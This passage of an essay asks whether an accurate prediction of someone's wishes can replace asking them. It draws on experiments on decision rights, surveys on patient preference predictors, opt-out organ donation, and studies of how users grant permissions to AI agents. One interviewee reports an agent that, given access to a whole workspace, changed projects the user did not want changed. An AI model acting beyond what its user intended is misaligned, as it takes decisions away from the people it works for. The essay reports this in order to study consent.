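If a system predicts twenty choices for each user, and each prediction independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, it will make one mistake per user on average and at least one mistake for about 64 users in 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting all twenty right, it would need to be right about each choice 99.74 per cent of the time. At the 85.1 per cent accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured, its chance of getting all twenty right is about 4 per cent.

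A predictor's mistakes about one person usually aren't independent, because if it is wrong about her attitude to money, it will misjudge many of her purchases. In the extreme case, a predictor with 95 per cent accuracy would be right about everything for 95 of 100 users and wrong about everything for the other five. Over twenty decisions each, the average would still be one mistake per user, but all the mistakes would affect those five people. If we use each group's average accuracy and treat each person's mistakes as independent, the fifth of users whom Wu and colleagues' predictor predicted best would each have about a 62 per cent chance of twenty correct decisions in a row. For the fifth it predicted worst, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

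## Experiments on whether people value deciding for themselves

Even a predictor that never made a mistake would take decisions away from people like Joan, who wants to decide about her own mole. Economists have tried to measure how much people care about deciding for themselves by seeing what they will pay to keep a decision. But people may pay only because they expect a better result if they decide, which is what Scanlon calls the instrumental value of choice. So an experimenter has to work out what the decision is worth as a means to a result, then see whether people pay more than that.

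### Separating the decision from its result

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes a two-part experiment. In the first part, people played a game in pairs. One player, the principal, started with the right to run a project and could pass that right to her partner, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, which might suit the two players differently, and decided how much effort to put in. Effort was a number that equaled the project's percentage chance of success and cost the player who chose it money.

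The principal names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent. If he has chosen at least that much, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. Whatever effort she expects from him, her best strategy is to name the level at which she doesn't care which of them runs it. If she names a higher level, she may run a project she would rather have handed over, and if she names a lower one, she may hand over a project she would rather have kept.

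Suppose a principal called Dana gets 200 points if the project succeeds and 100 if it fails, whichever version is chosen. With invented numbers, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If Dana runs the project, she chooses a 50 per cent chance of success, which costs her 25 points. She ends up with 175 or 75, or 125 on average.
2. If the agent runs it, she pays nothing for effort. A 25 per cent chance of success would be enough to give her the same average of 125.
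3. Dana nevertheless names 40 as the lowest effort she will accept. With the agent in charge at that level, she would get 140 on average.
4. She is therefore indifferent between 125 points with the decision and 140 without it, so the decision itself seems to be worth about 15 points to her.

This doesn't yet allow for Dana's attitude to risk, since the two gambles have different odds. In the second part, the experimenters showed each principal her own two gambles as plain lotteries, without mentioning the game, and found out how much certain money she considered each one worth. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent. The value of deciding is then

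value of deciding = certainty equivalent of the lottery if the agent decides − certainty equivalent of the lottery if she decides

Dana's caution affects both prices, so caution alone can't produce a gap between them. Overconfidence can't explain a gap either, because the effort number, not skill, determines the chance of success.

In this experiment, Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued the lotteries they faced when they gave up the decision 16.7 per cent more, on average, than the ones they faced when they kept it. Most participants put a positive value on deciding, and the result held across ten versions of the game with different payoffs. Participants valued deciding more when more was at stake. They also valued it more when the two players' interests were closer, so fear of a selfish agent can't be the whole explanation. That is relevant to the dermatologist, whose aims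 matched Helen's almost exactly.

However, a principal who keeps the decision also affects what her partner earns, so some of the 16.7 per cent may come from enjoying power over someone else, which Helen's decision about her mole does not give her.

### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tested whether people value control when it gives them no power over others. (This Owens is an economist, not the philosopher who wrote about consent.) Participants chose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and a bet that paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. Given their beliefs about their own and their partners' chances, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up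 8 to 15 per cent of the expected earnings from these bets to have the payoff depend on her own answer.

In the experiment described in the working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), the 108 participants were mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main version, they looked at each question for fifteen seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right, with a money reward for honest estimates. Only afterwards did they learn that they would choose between betting on themselves and betting on their partner. Each bet paid $20 or nothing, so they should have picked the one they thought more likely to pay, whatever their attitude to risk. Overconfidence would already have raised their estimates of themselves, so it couldn't explain why someone who gave her partner a 55 per cent chance and herself 50 per cent would still bet on herself.

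In this main version, the preference for control was modest. Participants bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 56.3 per cent implied by their own estimates. The gap was larger when the two estimates were within ten points of each other (65.8 against 53.8 per cent), and few people bet on themselves when the alternative was more than twenty points better. A separate group, who saw the questions but wrote down no estimates before choosing, bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. People may be less willing to give up a better chance for control when their estimates are in front of them.

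Participants also differed widely, which the average does not show. By the strictest calculation, 18 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent pattern paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it and 45 did neither. Many of the 45 still had a mild preference. Of the 26 who faced a choice between equally likely bets, 19 always bet on themselves.

Subtracting overconfidence in this way may remove too much. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* examines a common way of rewarding honest estimates, in which a participant wins a prize either through her own performance or through a random draw with known odds. A participant who prefers to rely on herself has a reason to overstate her chances. The experimenters found that this preference led people to state chances 18 per cent higher than they believed, and that at least 68 per cent of what would normally look like overconfidence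 was deliberate overstatement. Owens and colleagues used a method of this kind and acknowledged that it could make their estimate of the control premium too low.

Still, a quiz bet is quite different from Helen's situation. The partner in this experiment made no decisions for anyone, and participants paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance. They might have cared much less about choosing between two things if the choice required no skill.

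### Handing choices to a machine

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let participants make choices themselves or leave them to a computer algorithm. They recruited 54 people through University College London and analysed the results of 50. On each trial, participants saw two coloured shapes and tried to pick the better one. In some rounds a correct choice won £10 and a wrong one won nothing, while in others a correct choice avoided a loss of £10. The task involved no skill, because there was no pattern to find, and everyone was right exactly half the time.

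After 120 trials, participants could hand each further choice to an "artificial advisor" whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. Delegating paid more on average on half the trials, even after the fee, so someone interested only in money would have delegated half the time, but participants did so only about 29 per cent of the time. They kept the choice on nearly half the trials where delegating was better, and delegated on only about 5 per cent of those where keeping it was better. They favoured keeping the choice as much when they could lose money as when they could win it, although people might be expected to avoid responsibility for a loss.

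Participants were slightly overconfident, believing on average that they were right about 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for each person's belief about their own accuracy, the researchers estimated that participants would give up £2.50 per choice to keep control over gains and £3.53 over losses. Adjusting for attitudes to risk and loss, which the researchers measured with a separate set of gambles, made little difference.

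The correction for overconfidence is weaker here than in the quiz experiment, because each participant gave only one estimate of her overall accuracy, at the end, but had seen each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. She could have kept the choices she had a hunch about. The researchers also conclude that participants knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how well they delegated were accurate on average. But someone can know roughly how often she delegates badly without knowing that nearly all her mistakes are in the same direction.

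The participants may have disliked handing over any choice, or especially disliked handing it to a machine. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations because every advisor was an algorithm. Lübbecke and Schnedler cite a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could adjust the result slightly. A small say may be enough for many people, which gives some support to software that proposes a decision and lets the user change it.

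In more recent research on AI agents, people were more willing to give up decisions. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants gave the assistant permanent permission to share data, and some of Shimizu and colleagues' shoppers let the agent buy shoes without checking with them. Neither study measured how much people would give up to keep the decision. Someone who told the agent to check first might have wanted to decide, or feared that it would buy the wrong thing. Those who let it go ahead may have been glad not to have to decide, or may have thought the choice hardly mattered because the shoes were imaginary.

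### Paying for an identical result

In all these experiments, a person who keeps a decision can still affect what happens, or think she can. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, removed that possibility. They paired 604 students in Paderborn, Germany. One student in each pair worked on a logic puzzle that was easier than it looked. The other could then pay to replace her partner's solution with the correct one, without knowing whether her partner's was correct. Both earned a bonus if the submitted solution was correct.

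Of the 302 students who tried the puzzle, 225 solved it. The experimenters told these 225 that their answer was right and asked whether they would pay 10 cents to have it count instead of the observer's identical answer if the observer stepped in. Paying could not change their bonus, so neither risk nor overconfidence could affect the choice. It also could not punish the observer, who earned the same either way. Even so, 49 of the 225, about 22 per cent, said they would pay.

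Some participants might have misunderstood. To check, the experimenters offered most participants two identical ways of receiving their earnings in coins, one of which cost 10 cents more. Only about 3.5 per cent chose the more expensive one. In later sessions, participants could state how much they would pay to keep their own answer, and those who resisted would pay €2.10 on average, about a quarter of the €8 bonus.

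Lübbecke and Schnedler also varied what the observer would find out. About a quarter of participants resisted when he would learn that they had done so, whether or not he would also learn that they had solved the puzzle, so they don't seem to have resisted to prove their competence. When he would never learn that they had resisted, the share fell to 14 per cent. The fall is only borderline significant, but 14 per cent is still well above the error rate. Some people apparently wanted the answer to be theirs even if he never knew, while others wanted to tell him that it was theirs. If people resist partly to send someone a message, they might resist a machine that makes choices for them less than they would resist a person.

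This experiment comes closest to the central case, because the participants knew that the intervention gave them exactly what they would have had anyway. But they had worked out an answer, and the observer replaced it. That makes them more like Shiffrin's questioner, whose question someone else took over, than like Helen, who hadn't thought about her second mole. The instructions also called the observer's act "interference" and asked participants whether they wanted to "resist" it, which may have encouraged some to object. Nearly four in five still would not pay even 10 cents. If these students are typical, more people are like Agnes than like Joan.

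Uhl (2010, *Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others?*) studied what people think of someone who makes for them the choice they would have made themselves. He recruited 190 students in Jena, Germany, and offered them more money the earlier they came to the laboratory the next morning, from €17.50 at six o'clock down to €4 after a quarter past eight. Each student chose a time, then decided whether to commit to it. If she committed, she would get nothing if she was late. If she didn't, she could still come later for less money. Without knowing her decision, a partner also chose whether to commit her to the time. She could then pay small sums to raise or cut his earnings.

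Of the 188 students whose choices Uhl could analyse, 55 bound themselves. On average, they added €0.49 to the earnings of a partner who bound them and €0.64 to the earnings of one who left them free, a difference that was not statistically significant. So they didn't punish a partner who correctly guessed what they wanted and did it unasked, but they didn't give him extra credit for it either, as they should have if they cared only about results. The 133 who had left themselves free added €1.12 for a partner who also left them free and took away €0.06 from one who bound them. More than half of those who bound themselves declined to bind their partners. Uhl concludes that they respected a norm against interfering with other people's freedom, even though they restricted their own. With only 55 people and small sums, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in how they judged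 the two kinds of partner.

### From a taste for deciding to a claim

These experiments give a consequentialist a reason to ask. The sums people pay to keep a decision are rough estimates of something like v in the asking model, the value of being asked for its own sake. Choosing may also have useful effects. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* reports that people worked more productively when they had a choice, apart from any benefit of getting a task that suited them. An employer who correctly predicted which task each worker would pick, and assigned it without asking, would therefore miss part of the gain.

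*On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis based on experiments, found that people who valued decisions for their own sake tended to prefer determining things for themselves. Where they stood to lose money, they also tended to prefer that others not interfere. Dislike of paternalism was not a significant motive. This result, like the finding that people weren't resisting to prove their competence, fits Sheintul's idea of taking over what belongs to someone better than Cornell's idea of an insult. But it is evidence about what bothers people, so philosophers who disagree about what makes an act wrong can all accept it.

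Whether people will pay to make a decision doesn't show whether they have a right to make it. A teenager might give up a month's pocket money to choose where the family goes on holiday, but her parents don't wrong her by choosing. Many people wouldn't take ten minutes to vote, but an official would still have no authority to fill in their ballots for them. So the choice of 176 students to keep their 10 cents can't settle whether the dermatologist wronged Agnes.

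The variation between people causes a practical problem for anyone who goes by what they would pay. If about 22 per cent of people would pay €2.10 and the rest nothing, the average is roughly 45 cents. In the earlier example, where a dermatologist is right 99.9 per cent of the time, asking was worthwhile only if being asked was worth more than £1.50 to the patient. Going by the average, he should never ask, although asking would be worthwhile for about one patient in five, assuming that patients value deciding about their moles as much as students value deciding about logic puzzles. But he would first have to find out which patients those are, and that would usually take as long as asking them about the mole.

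## Surveys and vignette studies of being predicted instead of asked

The dermatologist would save no time if he asked each patient whether she minds not being asked. A researcher can ask a large sample once, and the answers may show how many people are like Joan and how many are like Agnes. But saying in a survey that you want to decide is free, so people may seem keener to decide in surveys than in experiments where they have to pay.

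### Patients and their relatives

In the survey that Mainz cites, 1,169 patients at a specialist hospital imagined that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. They gave their views on the original patient preference predictor, which bases its predictions on what similar patients want. About 79 per cent wanted it to play a part in decisions about their treatment, and 15 per cent didn't. Supporters thought it might help them get the treatment they would have chosen, or make the decision easier on their relatives.

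This is strong support, but only for a tool that would help someone else decide when the patient can't, so it isn't evidence about Helen. The support also depends on the tool's accuracy, and nobody has yet said how accurate it must be. Earp and colleagues say they will publish findings on what patients and relatives would require of a personalized predictor.

If a hospital used the predictor for everyone who lost capacity, it would go against the wishes of roughly one patient in seven. The 79 per cent who accepted the predictor can't give permission for the 15 per cent who didn't. But more than a thousand patients were able to say on a form whether they wanted it used, so the hospital could ask every patient on admission and keep the answer.

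Shalowitz and colleagues ended their 2007 paper by asking whether patients care more about who decides for them or about what that person decides. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of surrogates instead, based on interviews with 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made their guesses about the patient's wishes more accurate. One, whose husband of more than 60 years could no longer decide, thought it might reassure her that she wasn't alone. But 24 of the 26 said the surrogate should choose whether to use it, and one worried that compulsory use would "computerize the decision". Five feared that hospitals might use it to refuse expensive care.

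Several of the 26 thought a predictor might help other people but did not think they needed one. One man said he had a good understanding of what his wife would want. Some of them are probably wrong, since relatives often misjudge what a patient would choose.

Howard and colleagues see a fundamental disagreement between patients and surrogates. They cite earlier research in which most patients preferred an accurate way of deciding to one that spared their relatives stress, whereas surrogates think that whoever is responsible for a decision should also have authority over it. The disagreement may be smaller than this suggests, because many people don't want their wishes to bind their relatives completely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, surveyed 503 people aged 50 or over who lived near Ann Arbor, Michigan.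 Respondents read about four hypothetical studies of Alzheimer's disease, from a drug trial to experimental brain surgery, and said whether they would want to take part if they could no longer decide for themselves. They then said how much "freedom or leeway" they would give a close relative to go against that preference.

Depending on the study, between 57 and 71 per cent of respondents would give at least some leeway, but no more than 16 per cent would give complete leeway. If Ivor felt the same way about dialysis, a predictor that worked out only whether he would refuse it would miss that he also wanted Lena to have some say. We can't tell from these answers why people grant leeway. Ivor might want to spare Lena guilt, or he might expect her to know things about his condition that he couldn't foresee.

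Of people who would want to take part in a study, 74 to 81 per cent would let a relative keep them out, but of those who wouldn't, only 36 to 43 per cent would let a relative enrol them. People seem to mind less if someone wrongly leaves them alone than if someone wrongly does something to them. This would also explain why a dermatologist who cuts without asking seems to need a better excuse than one who leaves a mole alone without mentioning it.

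Survey answers on unfamiliar subjects can be snap reactions, so Kim and colleagues tested whether theirs were. They invited some respondents to a day of talks and small-group discussion, and sent others only the written material. The day of discussion made people more willing to grant leeway in three of the four cases, though the effect didn't always last a month. The written material made no clear difference. The majority's willingness therefore seems fairly considered, at least for research, since the questions didn't cover treatment.

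The same respondents were, on average, more willing to volunteer themselves for research than to enrol someone they loved. In a national survey experiment by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), people deciding for others also did not always follow their wishes. Participants read vignettes, or short invented stories, about older people in hospital. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had dementia and what planning he or she had done. Participants were much less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment for patients with dementia, and more likely to ignore those patients' wishes for it. When a patient's wishes were unclear, participants tended to choose what they would have wanted for themselves. A predictor could help when wishes are unclear, but it would do little for a patient whose relatives already know what he wants and ignore it.

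### How people judge consent in invented cases

Vignettes can also show what ordinary people think consent requires. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a woman called Jane had validly consented to donate her eggs to research. The average rating was 6.49 among those who read that she had received specific information about the research, 5.79 among those who read that she had received only broad information, and 4.87 among those who read that she had received none.

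Even the lowest average is above the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole participants didn't treat uninformed consent as worthless. They may have thought that consent can be more or less valid, which would fit Dougherty's view that acting without consent can be more or less bad. But an average near five could also come from participants who disagreed with one another or weren't sure. In their explanations, some mentioned how much Jane knew, others that she had consented, and others her preferences or the benefits of the research. We can't tell from Jane's case which of these matters most, because she both agreed to the donation and presumably wanted to make it.

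In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 376 people read the same conversation with a surgical patient. Some believed that a chatbot had sought the patient's consent, and others believed that a junior doctor or the treating surgeon had, so any difference in their judgments had to come from who they thought was asking.

Neither experiment varied whether the person would have agreed if nobody had asked. A direct test of the central case would do that, by giving each participant one of four versions of Helen's story:

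| | She would have said yes | She would have said no |
|---|---|---|
| **He asks her** | He removes the mole | He leaves it |
| **He doesn't ask her** | He removes the mole | He removes the mole |

If participants judged the two unasked removals equally wrong, they would be treating Helen's willingness as irrelevant. If they saw nothing wrong with the unasked removal she would have welcomed, they would be treating a correct prediction as equal to consent. If they judged that removal wrong but less wrong than the other, their judgment would fit Enoch's boxing example, in which willingness only lessens the wrong.

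Further versions of the vignette should state whether the dermatologist had good grounds for his prediction, because otherwise participants may blame him for guessing wildly. Some versions should also state that Helen doesn't care who decides, since participants who condemn him may be assuming that she does. The experimenter should ask separately whether he wronged her and whether he deserves blame, a distinction that Alexander, Hurd and Westen draw.

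### What people want AI agents to ask about

Researchers have begun to study similar questions about AI agents, whose users can usually answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 Americans who didn't work in software judged whether an imaginary assistant should take each of eight actions on its own. The actions included making an optional purchase the user hadn't requested, deleting obvious junk, permanently deleting an old record, and reading private messages to fill in some details.

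After answering these questions, 35 of the participants set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and looking at private information. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for ten. This suggests that most people are like Joan, but the categories were broad. Someone willing to let an assistant pay for a taxi but not a holiday may have chosen "ask me first" because no other rule covered both.

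The participants then supervised the assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. When their rules required the assistant to ask about one of these seven, participants approved it 133 times out of 199. A predictor that always guessed yes would have been right about two thirds of the time, but acting on its guesses would have taken away decisions that participants had just chosen to keep.

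Participants also went against their earlier answers, approving 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that were of a kind they had said the assistant should never take. Yan can't tell whether they had reconsidered, were tired of the questions, or cared less because the money was imaginary. If they had changed their minds, an assistant that held them to their first answer would have got their later wishes wrong. But one that predicted the change and went ahead would have acted against a plain refusal, like Enoch's daughter with the salt.

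Asking took little time. Participants who had set rules spent about nine seconds on each request, close to the ten seconds the dermatologist would have needed. They received about 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for a group that had to approve everything. Once the time spent setting rules was included, though, the rules didn't reliably save time. They also let through more of the unrequested actions, yet participants felt as much in control as the others, so people's sense of control is weak evidence of how much they have.

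People who use such agents for work report a similar gap between their principles and their habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. The practitioners' agents can change files and run commands on their computers. Almost all of the 107 were more willing to grant permission if the agent would only read something. About 62 per cent would never give it access to sensitive data, and 59 per cent would never let it see email or other personal information. Two thirds were less likely to agree to an action that didn't fit the task.

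In Yan's simulation, by contrast, participants who had chosen "ask me first" let the assistant read their private messages 17 times out of 23. Software practitioners may be warier, but they were also describing what they would do, while Yan's participants were clicking a button in the middle of a task.

Only 48 per cent of the practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, a fifth approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read and decided on each request called it exhausting. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines more than preference. They also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests. A predictor that always predicted approval would match 93 per cent of those users' responses, but it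 would be less accurate about what they want if they often approve without reading.

Another interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The user had permitted these changes but didn't want them, whereas Nora was happy with what Tom did without her permission. So a record of past permissions is an unreliable guide to what people want, even if they read every request.

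### Expecting a question and being owed one

These answers are good evidence of what people expect, and those expectations affect what people infer when someone acts without asking. If most users expect an agent to ask before it reads their messages, a company that skips the question gives them reason to think it doesn't care about their answer, even if they would have said yes. Correcting their spelling without asking gives them no such reason if nobody expects to be asked about it. Surveys could also matter in court, because presumed consent under the third edition of the *Restatement* depends on social norms, which surveys can help to show.

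But an expectation can be common without being justified. Suppose agents read everyone's messages without asking for ten years, until hardly anyone expected to be asked. Reading them would no longer convey disregard, and on Cornell's account it might no longer be an insult. Turner objected to this kind of result. Someone who agrees with Ripstein would say that the companies were still using what belonged to their customers without authorization, and that the customers had merely got used to it. People can also expect to be asked when they need not be. An employee whose manager has always consulted her about the brand of printer paper may feel slighted when he stops, though the choice was never hers.

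A survey might still be useful to the dermatologist. If it showed that, say, 80 per cent of patients want to decide about every mole, he would have a good reason to ask unless he knew that a particular patient was an exception. If it showed that 80 per cent didn't mind, and he stopped asking, he would be using other patients' survey answers to predict whether Helen wanted a say.

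## Policies and products that already presume agreement

Governments with opt-out organ donation already make this kind of guess about nearly every adult. If a woman dies without having objected, the law assumes she was willing to donate, and surgeons may remove her organs. Like Ivor, she can no longer answer. But the government could have asked her at any time in her adult life, and in that respect she is more like Helen. Some software agents now also assume their users agree, though most users could answer in seconds.

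### How opt-out donation works

Wales introduced opt-out organ donation in 2015, England in 2020, Scotland in 2021 and Northern Ireland in 2023. The details differ, but the law generally treats adults as having consented if they have lived in the nation for more than a year, could understand the rule and never expressed a decision. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025), 41.6 per cent of the UK population had registered as donors by March 2025 and 3.9 per cent had registered an objection, which left more than half with no registered decision.

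Specialist nurses still approach the family after a death, and in practice donation goes ahead only if the family supports it (McLaughlin, 2024). NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that families refused in 602 (55 per cent) of the 1,092 cases where deemed consent applied in the year to March 2026. They also overruled 167 people who had registered or stated a wish to donate. Relatives evidently find a person's decision more convincing than a presumption, since the previous year they supported donation in 86.5 per cent of cases where the person had opted in but only 48.2 per cent where the law presumed consent.

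Ireland made the same change in June 2025. Mc Donagh, in *Almost 65,000 people add names to opt-out register for organ donation*, reports that 36,687 people opted out in the first ten days and nearly 65,000 in just over a year, in a country of more than five million. More than half of the objections came in those first ten days, which suggests that opting out depends partly on whether people happen to be thinking about it.

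It is hard to tell how much these laws increase donation. *Estimated Association Between Organ Availability and Presumed Consent in Solid Organ Transplant* cites a review in which the number of donors rose by 20 to 25 per cent after countries such as Austria, Belgium and Singapore adopted presumed consent. But in the paper's own model of the same change in the United States, waiting lists improved only modestly even in the best case. Spain has an opt-out law and the highest rate of deceased donation in the world, but the reason may be its hospital programme, which Italy has copied with good results, rather than the law.

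The British figures are not encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) reports 1,397 deceased donors in 2021/22 and 1,429 in 2025/26, while the share of families who agreed to donation fell from 69 per cent in 2020/21 to 57 per cent in 2025/26. The law may still have helped, since consent might have fallen further without it. England's law also changed at the start of the pandemic, which made its effect harder to evaluate.

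### The fewer-mistakes argument

The philosopher Michael Gill defends opt-out donation without claiming that silent people have consented. MacKay, in *Opt-out and consent*, explains that Gill distinguishes two models of respect for autonomy. On the non-interference model, nobody may interfere with a person's body without her explicit permission. On the respect-for-wishes model, others should treat her body as she wishes. Gill thinks non-interference is right for competent people, so he would presumably say that the dermatologist should have asked Helen. His argument about the dead runs as follows:

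1. Doctors have to do something with the body of a brain-dead person, so they can't follow a rule against doing anything she didn't explicitly permit.
2. They should therefore treat her body as she wished.
3. The best policy is the one that makes the fewest mistakes about people's wishes.
4. Most people want to donate, so opt-out makes fewer mistakes than opt-in.

MacKay accepts the first step but thinks Gill has misdescribed the problem. A donor register records the wishes of living, competent people, whom the government can ask. He compares the government to a surgeon who knows that a new patient may need a blood transfusion while she is unconscious, and that many people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses. The surgeon should ask her beforehand, not wait until she is under anaesthetic and then work out what she probably wants. MacKay holds that respect for autonomy requires asking in advance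 when doing so isn't unreasonably burdensome, the decision may really arise, and people are likely to care about it. Organ donation meets all three conditions.

He thinks surgeons may take organs without consent from someone who never registered but clearly told people that she wanted to donate, because she can no longer consent and the surgeons know her wish from her own words. In his view, a guess based on what most people want is not enough to make taking organs respectful. In *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, Zambrano (2021) finds MacKay's objection unconvincing but also rejects Gill's argument, because he thinks the principle in step 3 is false.

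Step 3 gives every mistake equal weight. *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* (Gill, 2004) argues that removing organs from someone who didn't want to donate is unfortunate but "morally no worse" than failing to remove them from someone who did. *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* (Johansson and Broström, 2016) gives reasons to doubt this in a similar case, where a relative has to guess whether an incapacitated patient would have joined a study that won't benefit him. Wrongly enrolling him exposes him to some risk and discomfort, may use him merely as a means to other people's ends, and may violate his right not to be experimented on without consent. Wrongly leaving him out does none of these things, and he has no right to take part.

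The risk of harm matters less after death, but the other two reasons apply to organs fairly well. If surgeons take the kidneys of a woman who wanted to be buried whole, they use her body for other people's benefit against her wishes. Leaving a willing donor's kidneys in place also frustrates her wish, but she had no right to have them used. Kim and colleagues' respondents seem to have seen a similar difference, since they minded wrongful enrolment in research more than wrongful exclusion. Gill could answer that both women's wishes about their own bodies went unmet.

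### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 potential organ donors die, and they had registered at roughly the British rates, so 420 had said yes, 40 had said no and 540 had said nothing. Suppose also that 700 of the 1,000 wanted to donate, that everyone who registered recorded their real wish, and that surgeons follow the register without consulting families.

| | Willing, but organs not taken | Unwilling, but organs taken | All mistakes |
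|---|---|---|---|
| **Opt-in** | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| **Opt-out** | 0 | 260 | 260 |

Opt-out makes 20 fewer mistakes, but all of its mistakes are of the kind that is worse by Johansson and Broström's reasoning. If wrongly taking someone's organs is *w* times as bad as wrongly leaving them, opt-out does better only when 260*w* is less than 280, or *w* is below about 1.08. Someone who thinks wrongly taking organs is even a tenth worse should therefore prefer opt-in, as far as these people's wishes are concerned.

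The result changes if more people want to donate. If 900 of the 1,000 did, opt-in would make 480 mistakes and opt-out only 60, so opt-out would do better unless wrongly taking organs was at least eight times as bad as wrongly not taking them. Polls have put support for donation between about 70 and 90 per cent, so it is unclear how strong the argument is.

The count also leaves out whether people want to be asked. *Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death*, which discusses older American surveys, reports that 69 per cent of people were likely to agree to donate. In a later survey, about 57 per cent opposed presumed consent. Unless opinion had changed a great deal, some people must have been willing to donate but objected to having their consent presumed.

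The discussion so far leaves out the patients who need organs. In the last year, 434 people in the UK died while waiting for a transplant. Preventing such deaths may be a good enough reason for an opt-out law, and MacKay allows that such considerations could outweigh the lack of consent. But the need for organs is just as great when the dead person objected, so it isn't evidence that a silent person agreed.

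### What silence shows

In *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, Ben Saunders defends opt-out laws but rejects the idea of presumed consent. As MacKay reports his view, people who don't opt out have actually consented, just as committee members accept a motion by staying silent when the chair has said that silence means acceptance. This holds as long as the government has clearly communicated the rule and opting out isn't unreasonably burdensome.

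MacKay adds that people must understand that their silence counts as consent. He imagines Peter, an Austrian who saw some of the government's advertisements but didn't pay enough attention to learn that he was registered as a donor. It seems odd to say that Peter authorized anything. In a survey that MacKay cites, only 28 per cent of Europeans knew their country's rules on donation, and only 19 per cent did in Austria, which has an opt-out law. Saunders replies that ignorance of the law is no excuse, but that principle is about whether the surgeons broke the law, and MacKay is asking whether Peter consented.

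Silence might be evidence of willingness even if it isn't consent. But *Take my kidneys but not my corneas* points out that people may also say nothing because they don't know the law, haven't got round to objecting or have no preference. Some would give certain organs but not others, which makes a single presumption covering the whole body harder to defend.

In the example with 700 willing people, silence is evidence against willingness. Of the 700 willing, 280 (40 per cent) registered nothing, compared with 260 (87 per cent) of the 300 unwilling. The chance that a given person wanted to donate is 70 per cent before we check the register, but falls to 280/540, or about 52 per cent, once we learn that she registered nothing. It falls because many of the keenest people have already said yes. If people could register only objections, silence would raise the chance from 70 per cent to about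 73, so it would still be weak evidence.

Websites also treat silence as agreement. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that American privacy law relies on "notice and choice", under which a company publishes its data practices and a user may accept them simply by continuing to use the service. Global Privacy Control, a newer tool, instead lets users state their preference by setting their browser once to tell every site they visit not to sell or share their data.

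### Standing permission and inference

A person can likewise give a software agent permission in advance. Suppose Priya tells her agent to book her a train to Leeds every Monday for up to £60. The agent chooses the 8.15 and a window seat because she usually travels that way. If she would have preferred the aisle this time, the agent chose badly, but she had authorized the booking and left the agent to infer the details.

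Now suppose Priya has approved the agent's last twenty hotel bookings, and it makes the next one without asking. The hotel may suit her as well as the train did, but she never gave the agent permission to book hotels without asking. It inferred that permission from her past approvals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to set the threshold for approval. Users can set it themselves, for example by telling the agent always to ask before it sends emails, or the agent can learn it from their behaviour, for example by no longer asking about web searches if they always approve them. The choice of method hardly matters for web searches, but it might for payments.

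Standing permissions need interpretation too. If Priya says "book my trip", she may or may not mean to include travel insurance. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent that acts without using a particular permission can still seem to overreach if the user's real objection was to the aim of the action. The agent can't avoid inference altogether, but it can freely infer details that clearly fall within the permission and ask when it isn't clear whether an act does.

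Users may also grant more than they realize. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active users of its coding agent's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A user who didn't know this has given real permission, but a little like Peter, she didn't fully understand what she was agreeing to.

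### What users let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it work with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. If so, they are still supervising the agent, but only while they are watching. The data come from one company's product, which people mostly use for programming.

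Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of individual permission requests but reject 39 per cent of whole plans presented for approval. They may have many more objections than they express on individual requests, which they may be approving without reading.

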